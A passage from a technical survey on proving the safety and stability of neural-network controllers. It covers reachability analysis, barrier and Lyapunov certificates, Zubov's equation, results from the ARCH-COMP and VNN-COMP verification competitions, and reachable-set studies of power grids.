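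*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses that loss by treating the whole horizon as one function, with a copy of the plant and the network for every step. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, encloses each nonlinear part of the plant between linear bounds, as CROWN does for a neuron. When the overall bound is too loose, CLIPPER can split a neuron or cut the range of a state variable at some step. Cutting the range tightens every plant bound that uses that variable. Earlier tools that analyzed the plant and network together in this way used mixed-integer programming, which doesn't scale to large networks. CLIPPER can use graphics processors instead, although its function still gets longer with every control step.

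Both methods use discrete time steps, but the state of a car or a generator changes continuously. Akinwande and colleagues model one step as the current state plus the rate of change times the step length, and allow for a bounded perturbation. This formula holds the rate fixed during the step, but in a real plant the rate changes. A proof applies to the continuous plant only if the perturbation is large enough to cover the difference, and even then it covers only the states at the sampling times. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) keeps the differential equation. It uses CROWN to bound the network at the start of each control period, then computes Taylor-model flowpipes for the plant with the command added as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero.

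## Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

Reachability analysis follows the closed loop through time, so its errors can grow with every control period and its guarantee ends at the time horizon. A certificate avoids both problems. It is a function that assigns a number to every state, and the proof consists of checking that it satisfies a few inequalities at each state, without computing any trajectories. If the inequalities hold, the guarantee has no time limit. The hard part is finding a function that satisfies them.

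### Barrier certificates

Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates in 2004. Write the closed loop as x′ = f(x), with the controller's command already substituted into f. In the version that Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) use in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, a function B is a barrier certificate if

B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x,
B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x, and
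∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

The product ∇B · f is the rate at which B changes along the trajectory through x. Computing it requires the system's equations but not their solution.

To prove safety, suppose some trajectory led from a starting state to an unsafe one. B would be at most 0 at the beginning and positive at the end. Since B changes continuously, there would be a last moment at which it equals 0, and it would stay positive from then until the trajectory reached the unsafe state. But B is falling whenever it equals 0, so it would be negative just after that moment, which is a contradiction. The argument does not depend on the trajectory's length, so it holds for all time.

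The inequality must be strict if it is required only where B = 0. Suppose a system follows x′ = 1, starts at x = −1 and is unsafe for x ≥ 1. The function B = x³ is negative at the start and positive in the unsafe region, and its rate of change, 3x², is 0 where B = 0. The system still reaches the unsafe region after 2 s. A rate of at most 0 is enough only if it holds throughout the region, because then B can never rise.

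If a disturbance w also acts on the system, the rate must be negative for every w in the disturbance set. Control barrier functions use a similar inequality to limit the command while the system runs.

One of Zhao and colleagues' examples is a car that drives at constant speed 1 and has to follow a straight line. Let d be its distance from the line and θ its heading error, with steering command u:

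d′ = sin θ
θ′ = −u

The car starts with d between −1 and 1 and a heading error of at most 11.25 degrees. It is unsafe if d goes beyond 5 in either direction or the heading error exceeds 90 degrees. They train a network to steer, but the simple rule u = d + θ allows a proof by hand, with

B = d²/2 − cos θ + 0.2

At the start, B is at most 0.5 − 0.98 + 0.2 = −0.28. If the heading error is between 90 degrees and the model's limit of 126 degrees, the cosine is negative and B is above 0.2. If d is beyond 5, B is at least 11.7. The rate of change of B is d sin θ − (d + θ) sin θ = −θ sin θ, which is never positive for angles within the model's limit. B therefore stays negative, and the car stays safe forever. Because B never increases, d²/2 − cos θ never rises above its largest starting value, −0.48, so the car never gets further than 1.02 from the line.

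### Lyapunov functions

To prove that a system settles at an equilibrium, a Lyapunov function V must be zero at that equilibrium. At every other point in some region around it, V must be positive and ∇V · f must be negative.

A level set contains all states around the equilibrium with V ≤ c. If it is bounded and lies strictly inside the region, it is forward invariant. A trajectory could leave only by passing through a state with V = c and then reaching a higher value, but V is falling there. Trajectories inside the level set also converge to the equilibrium, because V falls at no less than some fixed rate outside any small neighborhood of the equilibrium, and it can't do so forever without becoming negative.

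If the level set contains all starting states and no unsafe ones, V − c is a barrier certificate, so the Lyapunov function proves safety as well as stability. The level set is needed even if V decreases throughout the region, because a trajectory that starts outside the level set, near the region's edge, could leave the region while V is still decreasing.

A small grid model shows how this works. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, which the journal *Automatica* published in 2025, study a two-machine power system whose equations are a swing equation in disguise:

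x₁′ = x₂
x₂′ = −0.5x₂ − (sin(x₁ + π/3) − sin(π/3))

x₁ is the deviation of the rotor angle from its balance point at 60 degrees, and x₂ is the deviation in speed. A second, unstable balance point lies at 120 degrees, where x₁ = π/3. The natural candidate for V is the energy:

E = x₂²/2 + cos(π/3) − cos(x₁ + π/3) − x₁ sin(π/3)

The energy E changes at the rate −0.5x₂², so damping removes energy whenever the rotor's speed deviation x₂ is nonzero. The rate is zero when x₂ is zero, which violates the strict condition, but only for an instant, because a rotor away from a balance point immediately starts to move again. E is about 0.093 at the unstable balance point. A rotor that starts on the stable side with less energy than that can't pass the unstable point, so it settles at the stable one.

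The same level set limits the speed deviation to 0.43, since x₂²/2 can't exceed 0.093. If relays tripped at a deviation of 0.2, one would use the smaller level set E ≤ 0.02 instead. Stability proofs for learned grid controllers need this extra step of choosing a level set within the frequency limit before they can guarantee that limit.

### Zubov's equation and the exact region

The largest set of starting states from which a system returns to its equilibrium is the domain of attraction. An ordinary Lyapunov function usually certifies only part of it, and nothing in the Lyapunov conditions shows how much is missing. The Russian mathematician Vladimir Zubov replaced the inequality for the rate of change with an equation that determines the whole domain:

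∇W · f = −Ψ(1 − W)

Ψ is a chosen function that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. Suppose W solves this equation on some region, is zero at the equilibrium, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, and approaches 1 at the region's boundary. Then, under mild technical conditions, the region is exactly the domain of attraction.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*, illustrate this with a system that has one state variable:

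x′ = −x + x³

The system has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. Between 0 and 1, x³ is smaller than x, so the state falls to 0. Above 1, x³ is larger than x, so the state grows without limit. Negative values behave symmetrically, so the domain of attraction of 0 is the open interval (−1, 1).

The function W = x² changes at the rate 2x(−x + x³) = −2x² + 2x⁴ = −2x²(1 − W), so it satisfies Zubov's equation with Ψ = 2x². W is below 1 exactly when x is between −1 and 1.

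The function W = x² comes from a general construction. Add up the squared distance from the equilibrium along the whole future trajectory:

V(x) = ∫ x(t)² dt, from t = 0 to infinity

For this system, V = −½ ln(1 − x²). It is 0.14 at x = 0.5 and 1.96 at x = 0.99, and it is infinite for x ≥ 1 because trajectories starting there never return to the origin. A network can't learn an infinite value, so the construction compresses V into the range from 0 to 1 by setting W = 1 − exp(−2V), which equals x² where V is finite. States that never return get the value 1. One can therefore train W on a box that extends beyond the domain of attraction without knowing where the boundary is.

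### Finding a certificate

The established method for polynomial systems is sum-of-squares programming. A polynomial that is a sum of squares can't be negative, and a computer can search for such a sum by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization. To prove that W falls or stays level wherever W ≤ 1, it is enough to find a sum of squares s such that −W′ − s(1 − W) is also a sum of squares. In the example, s = 2x² makes this expression zero, which completes the proof.

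The method needs much more computation as the number of variables grows. A polynomial of degree 6 requires a 10 × 10 matrix for two variables and a 1,771 × 1,771 matrix for 20, not counting the condition on its rate of change. The method also requires polynomials, so it cannot be applied directly to a ReLU network. The sine in the swing equation has to be approximated, and the proof then has to cover the approximation error.

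A neural certificate is a network trained to satisfy the conditions. Zhao and colleagues train the controller and the barrier B together. Their training penalty grows when B is too high at sampled starting states, too low at sampled unsafe states, or not falling at sampled states where B is close to zero. For the car, the controller has one hidden layer of 5 neurons, the barrier has one of 10, and the training states come from a mesh of 65,536 points. Training needs no simulation because the conditions apply to states rather than trajectories. The resulting controllers are usually safe but can follow the line poorly, so the training needs further terms to reward stability.

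A network's design can guarantee some of the Lyapunov conditions before training. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) builds V from the absolute difference between the network's output at x and at the equilibrium, plus a term that grows with the distance between them. This V is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere for any weights, so training only has to make V decrease along the system's trajectories.

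Sampled states alone rarely produce a valid certificate, so most methods use a loop called counterexample-guided training:

1. Train the controller and the certificate on a set of states.
2. Search for a state that violates a condition.
3. If there is one, add it to the training set and return to step 1.
4. If the search finds none, check the conditions on the whole region with a sound verifier.

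Early versions also used the verifier to search for violations, which was slow. Yang and colleagues instead use the kind of gradient search that α,β-CROWN runs before it attempts a proof, and they run the verifier only after training. This search takes little compute but can miss violations, so a network that passes every search is still only a candidate until the verifier has covered every state in the region.

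Even a small mistake in defining that region can invalidate the result. Yang and colleagues found one in the published code of an earlier method, which certified an aircraft model with six state variables. The check skipped every state in which any one of the variables was below 0.1 in magnitude, when it should have skipped only the box around the equilibrium where all six were. In a box that runs from −1 to 1 in each variable, this leaves about 47% of the volume unchecked. After its developers corrected the code, the earlier method could no longer complete the training for this aircraft.

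### Checking the whole region

One kind of verifier is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a given set of formulas. The user has it search for a violation, meaning a state in the region where V doesn't decrease. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid. Many of these studies use the solver dReal, which handles sines and exponentials by bounding their values with intervals and splitting the region into smaller boxes. It uses a δ-complete method of the kind Gao and colleagues introduced, so a violation it reports may be an artifact of its numerical tolerance.

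Such false alarms are almost unavoidable near the equilibrium, because V′ is zero there. Suppose a solver can bound the rate of change of W = x² only to within 0.1. The true rate is −2W(1 − W), so the solver can prove that W falls only where W is between about 0.053 and 0.947. Closer to the equilibrium or to the boundary of the domain, W falls too slowly for the solver to distinguish its rate of change from zero.

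Many studies leave out a small neighborhood of the equilibrium. In the *Automatica* study, Liu and colleagues cover this neighborhood with a separate proof. They split the system into a linear part and a remainder, x′ = Ax + g(x), and compute a quadratic Lyapunov function xᵀPx for the linear part. Then they check that the slopes of g are too small to cancel the decrease in this function. For x′ = −x + x³, P is ½ and the slope of g is 3x², so the check succeeds when 3x² is below 1, or |x| is below 0.577.

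Together, the two proofs cover all starting states with |x| up to 0.973, while the true limit is 1. W falls until it is below 0.3, where |x| is below 0.548. These states lie inside the region that the quadratic function covers, so they converge to 0.

The other kind of verifier is the branch-and-bound procedure of α,β-CROWN, which works on boxes, whereas a level set usually has a curved boundary. The verifier therefore takes a box around the level set and checks that at every state in the box, either V decreases or V is above c. A piece of the box passes if the verifier can prove one of these alternatives throughout that piece.

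### The Waterloo study

Liu and colleagues train a network to solve Zubov's equation. The training penalty measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation at 300,000 random states, from the known values at the equilibrium and outside the domain, and from values of W computed by simulation. The proof doesn't rely on the simulations. The networks in the main examples have two hidden layers of 30 neurons each, and all computations ran on a 2020 laptop without a graphics processor.

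The table gives the percentage of the domain of attraction that each method certified for systems with two state variables. The sum-of-squares certificates are polynomials of degree 6. The Van der Pol oscillator is run backward in time, so its limit cycle becomes the boundary of the domain. A larger μ makes this boundary harder to fit.

| System | Highest verified level of W | Neural certificate | Sum of squares | Verification time |
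|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, μ = 1 | 0.898 | 95.64% | 94.17% | 16 min |
| Van der Pol, μ = 3 | 0.640 | 85.12% | 70.88% | 7 min |
| Two-machine power system | 0.742 | 82.52% | 18.53% | 56 min |

The neural certificate covers an only slightly larger region than the sum-of-squares certificate on the first system, but one more than four times as large on the power system. For the power system, the sum-of-squares method had to replace the sine with a polynomial, and raising the degree of its certificate didn't help.

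In theory, every level below 1 gives a valid certificate, but the verified levels reach only 0.64 to 0.90. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to errors in the trained network and to a compromise on its size, because a larger network would fit W better but be harder to verify with dReal. The share of the region lost is smaller than the drop in level. With W = x², for instance, a level of 0.64 still covers 80% of the interval where W < 1.

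Neural certificates don't always outperform quadratic ones. On a system with ten state variables, a quadratic function certified the best possible ellipsoid, while a neural network small enough to verify certified a smaller region. For a pendulum with a simple linear controller, the quadratic check used near the equilibrium held everywhere, and dReal proved within a millisecond that the pendulum was stable from every starting state.

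The largest example has 20 state variables and consists of ten coupled Van der Pol oscillators. Liu and colleagues trained a small network for each oscillator and treated the influence of its neighbors as a bounded input. Training took 7.6 hours and verification 12.9 hours. They consider a system of this size too large for current solvers to handle as a whole.

In *LyZNet*, the paper on their software, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024) measured how much such a decomposition helps, using quadratic certificates on the ten-variable system. When each variable could range from −4 to 4, checking the whole system took 4.3 s. When the range was −10 to 10, that check was still running after 12 hours, while checking five two-variable subsystems took 2 s. The decomposition works here because the coupling is weak. A decomposition has to allow for the worst influence from each neighbor, and if that influence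 is strong, it may certify little or nothing.

None of these systems contains a learned controller. In the power system, for example, the equations are fixed and only the certificate is a neural network. A trained controller would add its own nonlinearity to the expression the solver has to check.

### Certifying a learned controller and its sensors

Yang and colleagues trained the controller and the certificate together. They were also the first to give a formal guarantee for a neural controller that receives only part of the state.

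The model advances in discrete steps, so V must shrink by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step: V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(state). The certified set S consists of the states in a box where V < ρ, provided that the next state from every state in S is also in the box. A trajectory that starts in S then stays in S, because V keeps shrinking and so remains below ρ.

Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in the box and then certified only the largest complete level set that fit inside. In an example from Yang and colleagues, each step shrinks two state variables by 10%, V is the squared distance from the origin, and the box runs from −1 to 1 in each variable. The earlier methods certify the circle of radius 1, with area 3.14. The new method certifies the whole box, with area 4, because no step leads out of it.

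The bigger advantage is that V doesn't have to decrease outside S, where the controller may be unable to stabilize the system. For a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves only in a vertical plane, training under the older requirement never eliminated the counterexamples.

The controllers are small, with two to four layers of 8 neurons. When the controller doesn't receive the whole state as input, a second network estimates it from the measurements. The estimation errors then become extra state variables, which doubles the dimension of the state space that the proof must cover.

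| System | What the controller sees | Variables in the proof | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | full state | 2 | 33 s |
| Path-tracking vehicle | full state | 2 | 39 s |
| Planar quadrotor | full state | 6 | 1.1 h |
| Pendulum | angle only | 4 | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor | six lidar distances | 8 | 8.9 h |

For the vehicle, the box runs from −3 to 3 in both variables, and the certified region contains the regions certified by all three earlier neural methods in the comparison. For the pendulum whose controller receives only the angle, the motor can produce at most a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. The earlier studies allowed more than eight times that torque, which makes stabilization much easier.

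The lidar result covers a smaller region. The quadrotor must hold a height of 1 m above flat ground, and the box allows it to start at most 0.1 m from that height and tilted by at most 36 degrees. The sensor model is a formula that gives the distance to the ground along six rays, cut off at 5 m. It includes no noise, and the only uncertainty in the proof is the starting state and the initial estimate of it. The proof can include this sensor because a short formula can describe its output, unlike a camera's.

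Yang and colleagues describe eight variables as still a moderate number and name dimension as the main obstacle. Earlier neural methods that used complete solvers had handled at most four variables.

### Later work

According to the 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues, counterexample-guided training usually needs a carefully designed starting point, and the resulting networks can be hard to verify even if they are correct. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) addresses the difficulty of verification by using the verifier's bounds during training. These bounds are differentiable, so training can directly improve the worst-case bound over each piece of the region. The method splits pieces where the bound stays too loose. A planar quadrotor controller trained this way was five times faster to verify.

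Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) brought Zubov's equation into controller training in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. Random sampling works badly in higher dimensions because most samples miss the domain of attraction. In a cart-pole system, which balances a pole on a moving cart, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box. The method instead uses the current W to pick states on both sides of the estimated boundary, and enlarges the box whenever converging trajectories leave it. A second stage removes the remaining counterexamples. The resulting regions had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods.

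The same work extended α,β-CROWN to a network's gradients, which a continuous-time proof needs to compute ∇V · f. On the systems it could verify, the extended verifier was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal. The proof leaves out a small level set around the equilibrium, so it shows that trajectories enter this set and stay there, but not that they converge to the equilibrium, a difference that hardly matters for most engineering purposes.

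The conditions need only a small change to handle disturbances. The tutorial allows a disturbance to add a limited amount v to V at each step, so that V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(state) + v. If V ≤ ρ at one step, then V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + v at the next, which does not exceed ρ as long as v ≤ κρ. For example, if V would shrink by 10% per step without disturbances and ρ is 1, disturbances can add as much as 0.1 to V per step. The system may no longer settle, but it never leaves the level set. For a grid, where load is always changing, a guarantee of staying in the level set is more useful than a guarantee of settling.

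### Certificates and reachability compared

A certificate has no time horizon and covers every initial state in the level set, so a new starting set inside it doesn't need a new certificate. Like a flowpipe, it is valid only for the closed loop as modeled. A continuous-time certificate doesn't cover a controller that acts in discrete steps, and a discrete-time certificate doesn't cover the states between steps.

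High dimension makes both methods harder, but it affects them differently. A reachability tool can start from a narrow set and only has to track the states the system visits, plus the tool's own accumulated error. Verifying a certificate requires checking the full region in all its dimensions, which can take a very large number of boxes. But each box needs only one evaluation of the rate of change or one step of the controller, so errors don't build up over time.

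A failed proof also means something different. If a reachability tool finds a real trajectory into the unsafe set, the system is unsafe. A counterexample to a certificate shows only that this particular function doesn't work. Take the system

x₁′ = −x₁ + 4x₂
x₂′ = −x₂

and the candidate V = x₁² + x₂². At the state (1, 1), V is rising at a rate of 4, so a verifier rejects it. Yet the system is stable from every starting state, and V = x₁² + 5x₂² proves it. For a large class of stable systems, theory guarantees that some Lyapunov function exists, but not that it has a simple form or that training will find it. After a failed search, an engineer can't tell whether the controller is bad, the network was too small or the training went wrong.

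One can also combine certificates with reachability analysis. If the analysis shows that every trajectory is inside a certified level set after 5 s, and that none is unsafe before then, the system is safe for all time. The certificate then has to cover only the neighborhood of the equilibrium, where it is easiest to find, and the flowpipe has to be computed only until the trajectories enter the level set.

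## What verification tools can prove on shared benchmarks

Researchers usually test a new verification method on their own computers and on examples they chose, so competitions allow a fairer comparison. In the 2026 edition of ARCH-COMP, which supplied the cruise control problem, four tools attempted 12 shared benchmarks on the same server. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the plant, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes. The table gives some of the results that Sasaki and colleagues published. A time means the tool proved the requirement, and a dash means the tool has no result.

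| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.12 s | 0.49 s |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | unknown |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | 67 s | – | 825 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | – | not verified |
| Navigation, training on sets | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |
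| Cart-pole | 227 s, smaller starting set | unknown | – | – |

No tool is best on every benchmark. CORA verified the quadrotor about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, but returned "unknown" on a double pendulum that CROWN-Reach verified in about a minute.

### Why some benchmarks are hard

Much of the difference comes from how finely each tool divides the starting set. For the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, CROWN-Reach split the set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only after shrinking each of the six starting ranges to 1% of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

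For the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach used 225 pieces and JuliaReach 72. CORA stopped with "unknown" after 5.6 s, so it might still have succeeded with more splitting.

Finding a violation is much easier than proving that none exists, because one trajectory is enough. A second double pendulum controller, labeled "more robust", had to meet a tighter requirement and failed. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found a violation in under 6 s.

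In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaching another must keep its speed below 0.2 plus about 0.002 times the distance between them. No tool has proved this for the full starting set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear limit, which is unique among the 12 benchmarks.

The starting set also leaves very little margin. At its nearest corner, the spacecraft's maximum starting speed is 0.396, and the limit there is 0.403. JuliaReach succeeded after halving the range of starting velocities, which reduces that maximum to 0.198. CORA's computed set instead grew uncontrollably over the 40 s, even though simulated runs looked stable, so a simpler speed limit might not have helped.

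The cart-pole controller has to bring the pole almost exactly upright within 8 s and keep it there until 10 s. It acts every 0.02 s, which makes 500 control periods, compared with 50 for the cruise control. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail because of this high frequency. CORA succeeded only with each of the four starting ranges shrunk to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume.

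### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The navigation benchmark has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Each must steer a robot around a square obstacle so that it is in a goal region at 6 s. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves a network by trial and error on individual states. The other's training algorithm replaced each state with a set of nearby states and adjusted the network using its outputs over the whole set.

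CORA needed 412 s and repeated splitting to verify the ordinary controller, but only 2.3 s for the one trained on sets, a 181-fold speedup. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces and 135 s for the ordinary controller, and 25 pieces and 22 s for the one trained on sets, only a 6-fold speedup. JuliaReach could verify only the controller trained on sets. That controller was easier to verify with all three tools, probably because its commands differ less between neighboring states, so the computed set widens less in each control period.

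This is one pair of controllers on one task, and the benchmark doesn't measure how quickly or smoothly the robots drive. Such training can reduce performance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes image classifiers trained to give the same answer when every pixel changes slightly. When the training allowed changes of up to 2/255 of the pixel range, the classifier labeled 83.5% of ordinary images correctly. With changes of up to 8/255, the same network design labeled 57.2% correctly. Verification against the larger changes ran out of time less often, on 1.3% of the images instead of 6.6%.

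### How the verdict depends on the model

In the pendulum benchmark described earlier, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the network with stepwise control in 0.6 to 4.1 s. immrax, which assumes continuous control, found a starting state from which the pendulum's angle drops below 1 radian too late.

Holding a command for 0.05 s acts like a short delay. Delays usually reduce damping, so the pendulum probably swings back slightly sooner.

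A digital controller acts in steps, so the sampled model is closer to real hardware. immrax's proof for the cruise control took only 0.12 s, but it covers a controller that updates its command continuously, whereas the other three proofs cover one that updates it every 0.1 s.

A tool's verdict can also depend on how it models people. In an aircraft benchmark, neural networks advise a pilot every second to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses among up to three accelerations that comply. The aircraft must avoid a near-collision whatever the pilot chooses. Because some tools can't handle every choice efficiently, the competition lets them assume a pilot who always picks the middle value, or one who always picks the value that brings the two aircraft closest together.

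When the aircraft starts by descending at 22.5 ft/s, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove that it is safe with the first pilot and find a near-collision with the second. At 19.5 ft/s, they prove that it is safe with both. Proving safety with both pilots still doesn't quite establish the original requirement, because a milder choice at one step could lead the networks to give worse advice later.

In one benchmark, a simple car model has to reach a small target within 10 s despite a tiny error in its acceleration. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified that it does, but JuliaReach treated the error as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover an error that varies during the drive.

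### Small controllers and no power grid

All of these controllers are small. According to Sasaki and colleagues, none has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Apart from the cart-pole, no benchmark runs for more than 50 control periods. Two of the 12 plants are road vehicles, in the cruise control and simple car benchmarks. None is a power grid, so the competition provides no direct evidence of how well these tools would handle one.

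Progress on these benchmarks has also been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) compared the four tools from 2026 and a fifth, NNV, on the same 12 benchmarks, which were already a year old. The four tools' verdicts hardly changed from 2025 to 2026. JuliaReach became faster, for example cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but the speedup came from rewriting its software libraries after changes to the programming language.

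### Larger networks outside the loop

VNN-COMP tests properties of a network's output over a given range of inputs, without feeding that output back into a plant. Its largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, compared with about 1,800 for the cruise controller. The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 of the benchmark's VGG-16 properties, which concern small changes to anywhere from one pixel to the whole image.

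The number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties on two transformer image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Transformers combine their inputs in more complicated ways than ReLU networks do. The ARCH-COMP controllers therefore aren't necessarily easy to verify just because they are small, and their repeated interaction with the plant adds a difficulty that VNN-COMP mostly leaves out.

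One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns power grids. Its networks take the loads on a grid as input and predict the cheapest way to run the generators. The tools check whether small changes in load can make the prediction violate power balance, line limits, generator limits or voltage limits by more than a tolerance. The networks have up to 680,000 parameters and 402 inputs. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 cases, proving the property in 62 and finding violations in 6.

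The result is encouraging for networks of that size, but the problem is static. It doesn't model rotors or changing frequency, and the network makes a single prediction instead of acting repeatedly. A grid can satisfy all these limits at its new operating point and still violate the frequency limit while moving to that point.

VNN-COMP also includes certificates, which reduce a question about a closed loop to one about a single step. In one benchmark, tools must prove that a Lyapunov function decreases for a planar quadrotor with a neural controller. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, a new entrant, settled all 80 cases, and no other tool proved any. To keep the problem simple, the benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and extending them to the original equations would require a bound on its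 error.

A second benchmark requires safety certificates for control tasks to hold throughout a bounded state space. Three tools settled all 12 cases, but the tasks have only two to six state variables, so dimension remains a limit here too. The same tools can handle image classifiers with thousands of inputs, but an image property covers only a small neighborhood of one image, while a certificate has to hold across the whole region.

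Vibecheck finished second overall. It settled 3,108 of the main track's 3,373 cases, while α,β-CROWN settled 3,164, and it gave no answer that the competition judged wrong. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which suggests that AI can already do much of the work of building a competitive verifier.

### Tuned tools and undetected errors

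In *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, Holzinger and Ladner (2026) describe how participants submit each tool in a software container, which an independent server runs. They judged all four tools repeatable, and the code is public. This is better than much published research, where outsiders often can't run the code.

Competition participants usually know the benchmarks in advance and can tune their tools to them, as Holzinger and Ladner point out, whereas someone applying a tool to a new system would usually start with the default settings. JuliaReach's error tolerance ranges from 0.000000001 to 0.5 across the benchmarks, and for the simple car its developers split one starting range into three parts and another into seven, and left the other two whole. The published times don't include the time spent finding these settings. ARCH-COMP has tried secret benchmarks, but only for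 linear and piecewise linear systems.

One VNN-COMP entrant, SuperSimple, gives a rough idea of what simpler methods can do. This deliberately basic tool searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds without splitting. It settled 46% of the cases in the main track.

Running times are also an imperfect way to compare methods. The tools use different programming languages, and the ARCH-COMP server's specification lists no graphics processor, although CROWN-Reach and immrax can both use one. A missing result could mean that a tool failed or that nobody tried it on that problem. A success shows that the tool can handle the problem with suitable settings, provided its software is correct.

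A sound method can still give wrong answers if its software contains bugs. VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one. Even so, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer in the main track that the competition judged wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate had 955. Agate's developer attributes many of Agate's to a late bug in how the tool wrote its counterexamples.

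Other errors may go unnoticed, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions. A false "verified" is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported all 200 properties as verified, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but a program that always answered "verified" would have received the same score, because the benchmark excluded most cases with known counterexamples and no tool found one in the rest.

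Rounding can make it unclear whether a case violates a requirement. On a VNN-COMP cruise control benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled all 50 cases and found 16 violations, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17. At least one case must have received opposite verdicts, yet none of the three tools lost points for it. The rules allow this when a counterexample falls short of a real violation by at most 0.0001, a gap that rounding could explain. An engineer can avoid this ambiguity by proving a slightly stricter requirement than the one the controller must meet.

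ARCH-COMP has no such penalties, so agreement between tools is the main check on its proofs. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach never contradicted each other on the same closed loop in 2026. Their agreement is reassuring because the tools were developed separately, although CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both rely on Taylor models and could share a conceptual mistake. Ladner and colleagues list a stronger check as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP: requiring each tool to output a proof of every property it verifies. A much simpler program could then check the proof, so users would no longer have to trust the verifier itself.

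## Proofs about learned controllers in power grids

The shared benchmarks contain no power grid, so the evidence on grids comes from separate studies, each with its own model and property to prove. For learned controllers, that property is nearly always stability. Operators also have to keep frequency and voltage within limits, but studies mostly check those limits in simulation or prove that they hold for grids without a neural network.

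### Reachable sets of grids before learning

Power engineers were computing reachable sets well before neural networks were used to control generators. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Review on Set-Theoretic Methods for Safety Verification and Control of Power System*, report that Hamilton-Jacobi methods give very accurate sets but handle at most four state variables, which is enough for one or two generators. Methods that propagate zonotopes handle more variables but need linear equations. Several studies of larger grids linearized the model and ignored the resulting error, so the sets they computed provide no guarantees about the original grid.

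In *Transient Stability Analysis by Reachable Set Computation*, Althoff, Cvetković and Ilić kept the full differential-algebraic equations and verified how the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test grid, responds to a disturbance. According to Althoff, in *Benchmarks for the Formal Verification of Power Systems*, this was the first method that could handle such equations with an amount of computation that grows polynomially with the number of variables.

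At each time step, the method replaces the nonlinear equations with linear ones near the center of the current set. It then bounds the resulting error over the whole set and treats the error as an unknown disturbance. Because the bound depends on a set not yet computed, the method starts with a guessed bound, computes the set and checks that the true error stays within that bound, much like the guessed box in the cruise control calculation. The method gets the matching voltages from the linearized balance equations.

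Bounding the error takes time proportional to the fifth power of the number of variables, so doubling the size of the grid multiplies the time by 32. In *Formal and Compositional Analysis of Power Systems using Reachable Sets*, Althoff tried two ways of dividing the computation. The first cut the 14-bus grid into two parts and computed a reachable set for each. These sets exploded in size after 0.27 s, because the calculation for each part had to allow for every combination of voltage and angle at the cut, including combinations that excite oscillations and never occur in the whole grid. The second kept a single reachable set for the whole grid and divided only the error calculation, which had been taking about 90% of the time. This lost almost no accuracy.

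In the main test, the largest power plant disconnects for 0.03 s and then reconnects. The starting set allows each generator's speed to deviate by 0.1 radians per second, or about 0.016 Hz, with small ranges for its angle and torque. The computation ran until the whole reachable set was back inside the starting set. The same argument applies again from there, so the proof has no time limit, provided that no new fault occurs.

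The proof for the 30-bus system, which has 18 dynamic variables, took roughly an hour. Simulating only the corners of the starting set would require 2¹⁸ runs of about 1.5 s each, or four and a half days.

The method also shows when it can't prove a case. A single simulation from the center of the starting set suggested that the 14-bus grid survives an outage of up to 0.323 s. But with an outage of that length, some trajectories from elsewhere in the starting set settled at a different operating point, and the computed set grew without limit. Althoff recommends starting from the simulated time and shortening the outage until the proof succeeds.

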